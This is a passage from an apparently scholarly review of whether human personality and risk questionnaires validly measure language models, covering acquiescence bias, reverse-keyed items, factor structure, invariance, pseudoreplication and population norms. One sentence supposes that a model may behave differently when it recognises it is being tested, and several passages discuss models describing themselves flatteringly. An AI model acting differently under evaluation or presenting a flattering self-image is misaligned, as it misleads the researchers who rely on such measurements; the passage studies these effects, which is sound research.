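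Tosato and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models are steadier partly because of the limits of the answer scale. Larger models' scores were more extreme, higher on desirable traits and lower on undesirable ones, and often outside the range typical of people. A model that answers 5 to almost every favourable item has little room to vary. A small standard deviation can therefore accompany the favourable answering that makes a percentile misleading.

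They also tested whether the answers were unstable because the items describe human lives. They reworded items throughout both questionnaires, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before, so human-centred wording cannot be the main cause. The reworded items may still measure something different in a model than the originals measure in a person. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Big Five inventories suit language models at all.

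## Testing whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in models and people

Giving a chatbot a human percentile depends on measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in models and people. Psychologists begin to check this by comparing how answers vary together in each group. Talkative people, for example, tend to like parties and seldom stay in the background, so answers to items about those habits correlate, and factor analysis identifies extraversion from the correlations. Sühr and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in a 2023 preprint, published in final form in 2025.

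### Agreement with opposite statements

In their first experiment the models answered as themselves. The researchers gave them a public 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared the results with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. For each respondent they calculated an "agree bias":

a = (mean score on ordinary items) − (mean score on reverse-keyed items)

The score a is the average answer to the normally keyed items minus the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, after the reverse-keyed answers are flipped. It should be near zero for anyone who responds to the content, whereas a program that answered 5 to everything would score 5 − 1 = 4. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, above 89 percent of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, a level that fewer than one person in 200 reaches. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that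 they were introverted.

This habit cancels out only on a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. If a respondent moves every answer δ points towards agreement, ordinary items gain δ and reversed items lose δ once scored, so the bias a is 2δ. If a fraction p of a trait's items are ordinary, the trait score moves by δ(2p − 1). For a bias of 1.5, δ is 0.75, and a scale with seven ordinary items and three reversed ones rises by 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 points. That is between a third and a half of a standard deviation in the human norms that Sakai and colleagues used.

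Sühr and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of post-training in which models learn to produce answers that human raters prefer. Raters may prefer models that agree with them.

### Factor analysis of a hundred characters

The second experiment used the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory. Each trait has 12 items, four for each of three narrower facets. The facets of extraversion, for example, are sociability, assertiveness and energy level.

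When the models answered as themselves, their answers varied too little for a factor analysis. Even at a temperature of 1, the GPT models gave the same answer to most items every time. The researchers therefore took 100 short character descriptions from a public dataset, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga daily, and had each model answer as each character. In one version, every item had a new conversation, and in another, all the items were in one conversation. A third version used no characters, and the researchers fixed the answer to the first item and let the model complete the other 59. Each version produced 100 questionnaires per model.

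They first ran a principal component analysis, which summarised the 60 items with five components, and then rotated the components so that each item would load mainly on one of them where possible. In human data, the 12 items for each trait load on their own component, with the reverse-keyed items having the opposite sign. No model showed this pattern in any version. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items. In the version without characters, Llama 2's answers formed two components instead of five.

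Sühr and colleagues then tested the human structure directly with a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides in advance which items belong to which factor and measures how well that structure reproduces the correlations in the data. One measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. They required at least 0.95. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from questionnaires completed in one conversation and the second from those with a new conversation for each item.

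| Respondents | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.94 / 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

People also miss the 0.95 requirement in every column. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues more generally that human samples often fail tests of fit and invariance, so we can learn little about a language model from its failure. That objection is fair if one looks only at the cut-off, but comparing the models with people is more informative. The one-factor version fits GPT-4's answers about as well as it fits people's, but dividing each trait into facets improves the fit for people and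 worsens it for GPT-4. Adding a factor for the general tendency to agree brings the fit for people close to the required level, whereas the same calculation did not reach a solution for any of the language models.

The comparison has weaknesses. The human figures for the first two columns come from an earlier publication, and the figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire. The analysis of the models' answers also fixed the correlations between facets at zero, which lowers the fit for respondents who treat sociability and assertiveness as the same thing. A sample of 100 is small for a statistical model with 60 items, which can also lower the fit. These problems make the exact gaps uncertain, but they do not explain the missing blocks in the component analysis.

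Sühr and colleagues did not test whether loadings and intercepts were equal in models and people, because the fit was so poor that the questionnaire failed at the configural level, the lowest one. Their study therefore provides no estimate of how far a model's score should be adjusted to make it comparable with a human one.

The last column shows why reliability cannot replace this test. Llama 2 had a higher alpha than people in one version, although the five-trait structure fitted its answers very badly. Serapio-García and colleagues had reported even higher reliabilities for PaLM models. Sühr and colleagues suggest this may be because the 300-item questionnaire in that study suits models better, or because PaLM is better at simulating varied personalities.

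### What counts as one respondent

The sample in this experiment consisted of 100 characters, all played by the same model. To see what such a sample can reveal, let u stand for whatever differs from one questionnaire to the next, such as the character description. The covariance between the answers x and y to two items then has two parts:

Cov(x, y) = E[Cov(x, y | u)] + Cov(E[x | u], E[y | u])

The first part is how the two answers vary together while u stays fixed, and the second is how their expected values move together as u changes. If the model answers each item in a separate conversation, the first part is zero because only u connects the answers, so all the covariance comes from what the researchers chose to vary.

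| One respondent is | What differs between respondents | What a covariance can show |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Training data, size and post-training | Whether models that score high on one item also score high on another |
| One sampled run | Random choices during writing | Whether an answer influences later answers in the same conversation |
| One system prompt | Instructions or their wording | Whether a change of instructions moves several answers together |
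| One role-played person | The description of the character | Which characteristics the model treats as going together in people |

Only the first row resembles the comparison between individuals that human personality tests rely on. Lin (2025) explains in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* how confusing the rows leads to statistical errors. If researchers ask one model 40 questions in one session, they have 40 observations from a single session, just as one person who reads 40 sentences is still one participant. Counting the answers as independent participants, an error called pseudoreplication, makes chance results look significant. By the same reasoning, the 1,250 simulated respondents that Serapio-García and colleagues created for each model are a large sample of prompts but a sample of only one model. Lin advises treating results from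 fewer than about five models as describing only those models.

Even separate models are not fully independent, since many derive from the same base model or share training data. If models in the same family resemble each other, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models, m is the average number per family and ρ is the correlation between members of a family. With 244 models, five per family and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the sample is worth about 80 independent models.

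### One questionnaire for 244 models

In a July 2026 study, Zierahn and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They had first compared the content validity of five Big Five inventories for describing language models. The original items did not have sufficient content validity, though items adapted for models could. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), lists "I leave my belongings around" among the items that cannot apply to a model.

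However, the adapted wording has no human norms, and some of its items may make little sense to the people who would have to answer them to establish norms.

The inventory that had done best in the content check was designed to distinguish between people. When the researchers gave it to all 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. The standard deviation between models was therefore about 17 percent of the overall standard deviation, since √0.03 is about 0.17.

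The five-factor structure did not appear either. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so any two of them shared at least about 85 percent of their variance. Correlations this high in human responses would not justify four separate scores.

Post-training offers a possible explanation. When Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the tuned versions scored closer to the socially desirable end. Mixing the two kinds of model in one sample can create correlations between traits that are otherwise unrelated. If a fraction q of the models are tuned, and tuning moves two such traits by D standard deviations, measured within each kind of model, the correlation across the whole sample is

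r = q(1 − q)D² / (1 + q(1 − q)D²)

The effect is largest when half of the models are tuned. A shift of two standard deviations then gives r = 0.5, but producing a correlation of 0.92 would take a shift of almost seven standard deviations. Unless the shift was that large, the traits must also have risen and fallen together among models of the same kind, as they would if some models answer more favourably than others. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examines such answering habits across 56 models.

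Models can still differ from one another despite the 3 percent figure. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had 10 models rate more than 100,000 words for qualities such as concreteness, emotional arousal and morality. On average, 16.9 percent of the variance in ratings came from how particular models rated particular words, rather than from judgements all the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, or random variation. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on other scales than from those of other models. Averaging a dozen items into a trait score discards most differences of this kind. It is still unknown whether these differences affect what models do.

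### The argument against giving human tests to models

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025), Sühr and four colleagues, including three from the earlier study, generalize from these problems. They argue that reading a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait is an "ontological error." They write that a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead.

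Their reasoning follows the steps psychologists use to build a test. Psychologists start with a theory of how people differ, write items for a defined population, and estimate the loadings from a sample of that population. A language model lies outside that population, so the loadings may be wrong for it. The theory may be wrong for it too, because it summarises the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives, and models may differ from one another in other ways. The researchers concede that nobody can prove that a model has no personality. But one can test whether the human measurement model fits a language model's answers as well as it fits people's.

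They also object to inferring that a model has a human-like personality from average scores that resemble human averages. Human averages on a five-point scale are often near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. A respondent who gives the same answer to every item on a balanced scale scores exactly 3, so similar averages are weak evidence of a human-like personality. For example, *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compares real respondents with respondents simulated by a language model on a questionnaire with four subscales. Typical scores did not differ significantly on any subscale, but the spread differed greatly on all of them, and a shared four-factor structure did not fit the two groups acceptably.

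The position paper illustrates unequal loadings with a BFI-2 item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item loaded 0.60 on openness, so openness explained about 36 percent of the variance in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of 1, the loading was 0.25, so openness explained only about 6 percent. All five components together explained about 18 percent of the variance in GPT-4's answers to this item and 42 percent in people's.

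This example is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4's loading comes from random variation between runs under one prompt, and we would have no reason to expect five factors in one person's repeated attempts either. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time. They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. Zierahn and colleagues' study of 244 models is better evidence for the same conclusion because its respondents are separate models.

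Lin takes a less restrictive view, allowing researchers to adapt a human concept for models if they keep its theoretical core, remove content that presupposes a human life and avoid the human name until they have shown that the measurements are equivalent. A model can't show conscientiousness as effortful self-discipline, but it may follow instructions meticulously and organise its answers well. Lin suggests calling this a "response-organization tendency". Before researchers compare models' averages with people's, Lin requires them to establish scalar invariance. For answers on a graded scale, the equivalent requirement is threshold invariance, which means that models and people move from one answer option to the next, for example from "neutral" to "agree", at the same trait level.

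### Models that answer for real people

Models reproduce human correlations much better when they predict the answers of real individuals. Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), tested 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 272 people's answers to one psychological scale and had it predict the same people's answers to six others. The correlations between the predicted scores followed the human pattern but were generally stronger.

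Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, found the same exaggeration with 816 Chinese participants. They gave language models each person's answers to 20 Big Five items and had them predict that person's answers to nine other questionnaires. When they plotted Gemini 2.5's correlations against the human ones, the points lay close to a line with a slope of 1.42 (R² = 0.92), so a correlation of 0.30 among people becomes about 0.43 in the model's predictions. Every language model they tested had a slope above 1.

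Part of the exaggeration may come from the noise in human answers. Random error weakens observed correlations:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales. If both were 0.70, a model that predicted people's true scores without error would produce correlations 1/0.70 = 1.43 times the observed ones, almost exactly Gemini's slope. Hsu and colleagues corrected for measurement error, however, and the models' correlations were still stronger than people's.

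The design of the task can explain more of it. If a formula predicts both stress and insomnia from a person's neuroticism score alone, its two predictions correlate perfectly because they depend on the same number. Real stress and insomnia correlate less strongly because they also depend on jobs, illnesses and noisy neighbours. A language model that has seen only one questionnaire has similarly limited information.

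*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models as substitutes for survey respondents, attributes the problem to how models play a character, treating its description as a single coherent direction and applying it to items that people regard as separate matters. The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the median model, the standard deviation of answers to an item was 0.55 times the human figure on one questionnaire and 0.47 times on another.

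Newer models can nevertheless pass the test that GPT-4 failed in 2023, at least when given data about real people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's Big Five answers with those of "digital twins", models that receive data about a particular person and answer as that person. Twins based on Gemma 4 31B reached configural invariance with several kinds of input, even demographic data alone. Twins based on Qwen 3.5 Plus failed with one kind of input and passed with others only after some items were removed. But configural invariance is two levels below the level needed to give a model a percentile among people.

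The human structure in these experiments comes partly from the people the model portrays and partly from the model itself. The people account for the differences between one questionnaire and the next, and the model supplies the rule for predicting a person's answers on one scale from their answers on another. Hsu and colleagues found signs of that rule inside the models. They looked for directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that separated contrasting psychological descriptions. In the large instruction-tuned models, the arrangement of these directions matched the relations between the psychological scales. Base models showed no such arrangement. Across the 14 models, those with a clearer internal arrangement tended to show stronger exaggeration in their answers (r = 0.68).

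So the models do contain organised knowledge of how human traits go together, but that doesn't mean they have those traits. The same distinction applies to human raters. In *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?*, Frank Passini and Warren Norman (1966) had students rate classmates they had barely met, and the ratings still produced the five familiar factors. The raters could hardly have observed those traits, so the structure must have come largely from their ideas about which traits belong together. The ratings did not measure how talkative or anxious the raters themselves were.

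If the structure found in people's answers also organised the models' own dispositions, it should appear when models answer as themselves. It did not appear across the 244 models, which suggests that it comes from portraying a character. The internal directions might still influence an assistant with no assigned character, since post-training gives an assistant something like a character of its own. To test this, researchers would need to change the activations along one of these directions and record what the assistant does in ordinary tasks.

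### How psychologists study personality in animals

Animals cannot fill in questionnaires, so psychologists often ask people who know them well, such as zoo keepers, to rate each animal on a list of traits. They check that independent raters agree and then analyse the factor structure separately for each species. In *The Five-Factor Model Plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality* (1997), James King and Aurelio Figueredo collected ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives and found five factors that resembled the human ones, plus a broad sixth factor for dominance. In *Personality Dimensions in Spotted Hyenas* (1998), Samuel Gosling had four observers rate 34 hyenas and found a different set of factors: assertiveness, excitability, agreeableness towards humans, sociability and curiosity. He found no separate factor for conscientiousness.

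Scores from such studies compare an animal with others of its species. Comparisons between species have to begin with the factors, because a hyena cannot have a percentile for conscientiousness if hyenas do not vary in it. The method avoids two difficulties that arise with language models, because each animal is clearly one respondent and cannot shade its answers to make a good impression. Raters may still project human traits onto an animal, so researchers also compare the ratings with records of its behaviour.

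In a similar study of language models, observers would rate records of what many models did in the same situations. Researchers would then look for factors across the models before naming any with terms from human psychology. Unlike the animals that zoo keepers rate, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

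## A study of 56 models that separates traits from answering habits

Sühr and colleagues found that three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Three models are too few to show how much such habits contribute to differences between models' scores. Jelena Meyer, David Garcia and Dirk Wulff used 56 models to measure the contribution of response bias, the habit of favouring one end of the scale or one labelled option, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (June 2026).

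Of the 56 models, 46 have publicly available weights and between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The other ten are proprietary: three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, a Gemini model and Grok 4.2. All are post-trained assistants. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a new conversation at temperature 0.

The models took two sets of tests that large samples of people had already taken. The first was the IPIP-NEO-300, the 300-item Big Five questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues also used, with answers from 20,993 people. The second came from *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), which tested 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in day-long sessions in Basel and Berlin. Its 39 measures include questionnaires about willingness to take risks, tasks such as choosing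 between lotteries (mostly for real money), and reports of risky habits such as smoking and gambling. Meyer and colleagues took 24 scales and tasks from this set, which made 29 instruments with the five personality traits. The share of reverse-keyed items in each instrument ranged from none to half.

### Splitting a score into trait and bias

The method starts from a simple model of a single answer:

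x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trait level θ is in points on the same scale. The key k is +1 for an ordinary, forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive if the respondent leans towards the upper end of the scale and negative if it leans towards the lower end. The error ε covers everything else.

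Averaging over many items removes most of the error. Let F be the mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before anyone flips them. Setting k to +1 and −1 gives

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

A higher trait level raises F and lowers R, while a higher bias raises both. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

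θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

The bias b is half the "agree bias" that Sühr and colleagues calculated.

Suppose a model takes an invented caution questionnaire and averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. It agrees that it checks its work but also tends to agree that it acts before thinking. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. If the norm group has a mean of 3.3, a standard deviation of 0.6 and no bias on average, the model's percentile depends on which items the tester uses.

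| Items in the questionnaire | Score after flipping | z | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed only | 4.2 | 1.5 | 93 |
| Seven forward-keyed, three reverse-keyed | 3.66 | 0.6 | 73 |
| Equal numbers of each | 3.3 | 0 | 50 |
| Reverse-keyed only | 2.4 | −1.5 | 7 |

The same answering habits make the model look very cautious, average or reckless. Scoring errors can have a similar effect. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) corrects the pair's earlier audit of models as survey respondents. For 13 of the 68 items, the audit had compared people's flipped answers with the models' unflipped ones. The correction changed the order of the models, but the audit's main conclusion held.

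The 50th percentile in the table is the best of the four estimates, but it is weak evidence that the model is as cautious as an average person. A model that answered 4 to everything would get a trait estimate of exactly 3, the 31st percentile in this norm group, without responding to the content of any item.

The calculation also assumes that the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item. If the bias were 0.9 points on forward-keyed items and 0.5 on reverse-keyed ones, the trait estimate would be 0.2 points too high, which is a third of a standard deviation in this example. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a study of a very short personality test for people, says it is too much to hope that balanced keying removes all effects of indiscriminate agreement.

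### What distinguishes one model from another

The same two means show whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. Across a sample of respondents, the covariance of F and R is

Cov(F, R) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

Differences in bias move F and R in the same direction and contribute a positive amount. Differences in trait move them in opposite directions and contribute a negative amount. A negative correlation between F and R therefore means that the trait varies more, and a positive one means that the bias varies more. If trait and bias are uncorrelated and there are enough items for the error to be negligible, the correlation r also gives the share of the variation that is due to bias:

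Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + r) / 2

Meyer and colleagues calculated the correlation for each Big Five trait.

| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models (95% interval) | 51 models whose answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 (0.58 to 0.83) | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 (0.45 to 0.77) | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 (0.69 to 0.88) | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 (0.42 to 0.75) | +0.55 |
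| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 (0.51 to 0.80) | +0.59 |

People who agree that they worry tend to disagree that they keep their cool. Models that agree more with the first statement tend to agree more with the second as well. Bias accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models. The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number in reply to all 300 items. Without them the correlations are weaker but still clearly positive. (The intervals treat the models as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow.)

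These percentages describe differences between respondents, so they don't mean that 81 to 90 percent of any one model's score is bias. They also don't show how much the models would differ in trait if the bias were gone. On a scale from 1 to 5, neither F nor R can go outside that range, which implies

|θ − 3| + |b| ≤ 2

where θ and b are the estimates from the two means. A respondent with a strong bias has little room left to express a trait. Strong biases therefore hold down the measured trait differences between models.

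The same limit means that response bias cannot explain some earlier findings. Sakai and colleagues reported a conscientiousness score of 4.69 for GPT-5. On a balanced scale, a score that high leaves room for a bias of at most 0.31, because the model must have agreed with nearly all the forward-keyed items and rejected nearly all the reverse-keyed ones. A model that describes itself flatteringly would also answer this way, and the method would count its answers as trait. Reverse-keyed items can therefore correct a percentile for response bias but not for flattering self-description.

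### Bias in larger and proprietary models

Among the 46 models with public weights, larger models had only slightly less bias. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

The proprietary models were less biased than the others, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the median on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. Because there were only ten proprietary models, the researchers treat most of the results for them as descriptive.

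They also scored every respondent twice on 14 instruments, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed items, and used an index to summarize the bias that separates the two profiles. The average person scored 0.09 on this index, proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the other models averaged 0.48. Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, and even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had clearly different profiles depending on which items were used. But the human figure comes from averaging many people's answers, which removes random error and also cancels out some people's tendency to agree with items and others' tendency to disagree. Comparing the models with the median person is fairer, and by that standard the best models are close to people on some traits.

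Bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51 on the same index) than on the personality questionnaire (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more material about personality tests, including how people usually answer them.

### Why a biased test can look reliable

For a test of a given length, Cronbach's alpha depends on the average correlation between items. After flipping, a forward-keyed answer contains θ + b and a reverse-keyed answer contains θ − b. Two items with the same key therefore have a covariance of Var(θ) + Var(b), while two with opposite keys have Var(θ) − Var(b). On a long test where a fraction p of the items are reverse-keyed, the average covariance is about

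Var(θ) + (1 − 2p)² Var(b)

The fraction of the variance in bias that counts as consistency is (1 − 2p)², where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. All of it counts when no items are reverse-keyed, 16 percent counts when 30 percent are, and none counts when half are. Balanced keying should therefore remove consistency that comes from bias and preserve consistency that comes from the trait.

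On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average correlation between items of 0.61 and an alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which test users would normally consider good or excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the average correlation between items for models and −0.41 for people. Human answers were less consistent than the models' on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but more consistent on balanced ones.

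Alpha fell below zero on some balanced instruments, reaching −0.52 on one task. This can happen because, for any item on a balanced scale, more of the other items are keyed the opposite way than the same way. On a ten-item scale, for example, five of the other nine items are keyed the opposite way and four the same way, so bias alone pushes the average correlation slightly below zero.

The pattern held in all ten versions of the experiment, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95 and little difference between smaller and larger models. The versions differed in whether earlier items stayed in view, in whether the models wrote an answer or the researchers read their probabilities for each option, and in the order of the options. Difficulty with words such as "not", which are common in reverse-keyed items, doesn't explain the pattern, because leaving out the negated items changed the Big Five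 correlations between F and R by at most 0.08.

This finding undermines high reliability figures from one-sided questionnaires, but it applies less to some earlier studies than to others. Serapio-García and colleagues found alphas in the 0.90s on the IPIP-NEO, but its traits have nearly balanced keying, so bias alone is unlikely to have produced them. Their models also answered as characters with different self-descriptions, which made the traits vary in a way they may not when models answer as themselves.

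### Lotteries and other risk tasks

Researchers who distrust questionnaires often use behavioural tasks, in which a respondent makes choices instead of describing itself. Answering habits can be mistaken for traits there too. Suppose one problem offers a sure 50 euros as option A and a gamble as option B, and the next swaps the labels. A respondent that likes risk chooses B and then A, while one that favours the label B chooses B both times. If the gamble were always option B, both would look like consistent risk-takers.

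Meyer and colleagues found that the models' choices on such tasks became inconsistent under balanced keying, just as their questionnaire answers did. The decisions from description task gives less clear evidence than the questionnaires because its keying coincides with whether the gambles involve gains or losses. Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A respondent with that preference would choose the same label throughout and look biased toward it. In the lotteries, people saw the options in random order while the models saw them in a fixed order, so the human and model versions had different keying.

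The human results are also a weak standard for these tasks. Frey and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.08 between the behavioural measures, and 0.06 between those measures and the questionnaires about risk. People's rankings across several tasks were hardly more consistent than chance. The questionnaires correlated with one another at an average of 0.20, and a general factor drawn from them extended to actual risky habits and was stable over six months in a subsample of 109 people. Someone's percentile on a lottery task is therefore a poor guide to their percentile on the next task, and a model's percentile on one such task cannot be more informative than that.

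### What the bias might be

In the larger study, some models leaned towards the upper end of the scale and others towards the lower end. Sühr and colleagues suspected that human raters teach models to agree, but that alone would not explain the models that leaned towards the lower end.

Studies of yes-or-no questions also find biases in different directions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, rephrased questions about legal texts in several ways and put more than 37,000 variations to five models. In English the models leaned towards "no", and all but one did so even when "no" meant agreeing with the proposed answer. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". A general tendency to please cannot explain all these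 results.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) offers a different account of what models' answers have in common. The researchers gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension explained 47.1 percent of the variation in scores. They interpret this dimension partly as readiness to claim inner experiences and partly as socially desirable answering.

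Keying complicates that interpretation. A follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), divided the dimension into two parts. One part, the readiness to claim distress, loss of control and other states that assistants usually disclaim, correlated 0.89 with a general tendency to agree. Of the 240 original items that best represented this part, only 14 were reverse-keyed. With so few, it is hard to distinguish a model that claims distress from one that agrees with most statements. The researchers then wrote new scales in which four of the 24 items were reverse-keyed, but the raw scores still correlated about 0.6 with agreement.

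### Limits of the study

At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most probable answer, which can exaggerate a slight preference. A model that gives option B a probability of 55 percent and option A 45 percent will choose B every time, whereas sampled answers would be nearly balanced. Meyer and colleagues consider it implausible that sampling would change the results substantially, because the effects are so large. Plisiecki and colleagues provide some support for this view, since they found a tendency to agree in answers sampled at a temperature of 1. Neither result shows how large the bias of a particular proprietary model would be in normal use.

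The study treats each model as one respondent in its default state and covers only personality and risk. It includes no base models, so the researchers cannot tell whether the bias arises in the original training on text or in post-training.

Meyer and colleagues do not conclude that models have no dispositions. Their results could mean that human tests are unsuitable for models, or that models lack stable dispositions of the human kind because their behaviour depends so heavily on context. The word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff gives some reason to expect that better tests would find stable differences. In that study, the share of variation that came from particular models' reactions to particular words ranged from 4.8 percent (for how pleasant a word is) to 34 percent (for whether it seems masculine or feminine).

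Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the answer scale for half of the existing items, so that 5 means "strongly agree" on some and "strongly disagree" on others. This might be an easier remedy than writing reversed items, but they have not tested it. Reversing the scale for every item did not help in their experiments.

### How much the prompt format matters in 13 small models

Response bias is only one way that test format affects scores. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, examined others in 13 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had the models play five characters, such as a 28-year-old who enjoys yoga and street photography and puts off reviewing her finances. They wrote each character description in five ways and combined these with five versions of the instructions, five wordings of each item and five sets of answer labels, such as 1 to 5, A to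 E or I to V. This gave 3,125 prompts per item for each model.

For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the five answers. They compared sets of probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn one set into the other. On the Big Five Inventory, answers to prompts that were supposed to mean the same thing differed by 0.50 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. Changing the instructions or answer labels usually shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the character description did. Larger Llama and Qwen models were more stable than the smallest ones in their families, but the smallest Ministral and Gemma models were the most stable in theirs.

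Schwager and colleagues then asked how much of the explained variation came from format and how much from the choice of character:

artefact share = (variation from the four format components) / (that variation + variation from the character)

For many items the share exceeded 50 percent, even in the largest models. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to simulate different people with small models. But the formula compares four format components with one for character, so the share would be 80 percent if all five had equal effects. At 50 percent, the choice of character explains as much as the four format components together. The result also depends on the characters, since more extreme ones would have produced larger differences. The study did not include a human comparison, although rewording affects people's answers too.

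Schwager and colleagues did not reverse the order of the options, so they could not tell a preference for one end of the scale from other effects of format. Meyer and colleagues measured that preference directly and found that a model's bias was more stable within one questionnaire than across questionnaires and tasks. Each test therefore needs its own reverse-keyed items, because a bias measured on one test can't be subtracted from scores on another. The test's human norms also have to come from the same balanced set of items.

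## Values and attitude surveys: which people and which language

Human norms also have to come from a suitable group of people, and the choice of group matters most for values and opinions, where national populations differ most. Take an invented example in which a model scores 3.75 on the importance of tradition, on a scale from 1 to 6. The mean is 3.0 in country A and 4.5 in country B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The model is then at the 77th percentile in A and the 23rd in B. Its percentile among both populations together is

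P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the percentiles in the two countries and w₁ and w₂ are the countries' shares of the combined population. If the countries are equally large, the model is at the 50th percentile. If B has four times as many people as A, it is at the 34th.

Researchers who want a worldwide comparison often use the World Values Survey, which repeats many of its questions every few years. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Pooling the answers without weighting by population therefore gives a country of three million people about as much influence as a country of a billion.

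### Measuring the distance between a model and a population

Two datasets from 2023 set the pattern for comparing models' opinions with those of particular groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The paper compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded, with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups.

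For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They then compared this distribution, D₁, with the distribution of people's answers, D₂. The alignment score is the average over all questions of

1 − W(D₁, D₂) / (N − 1)

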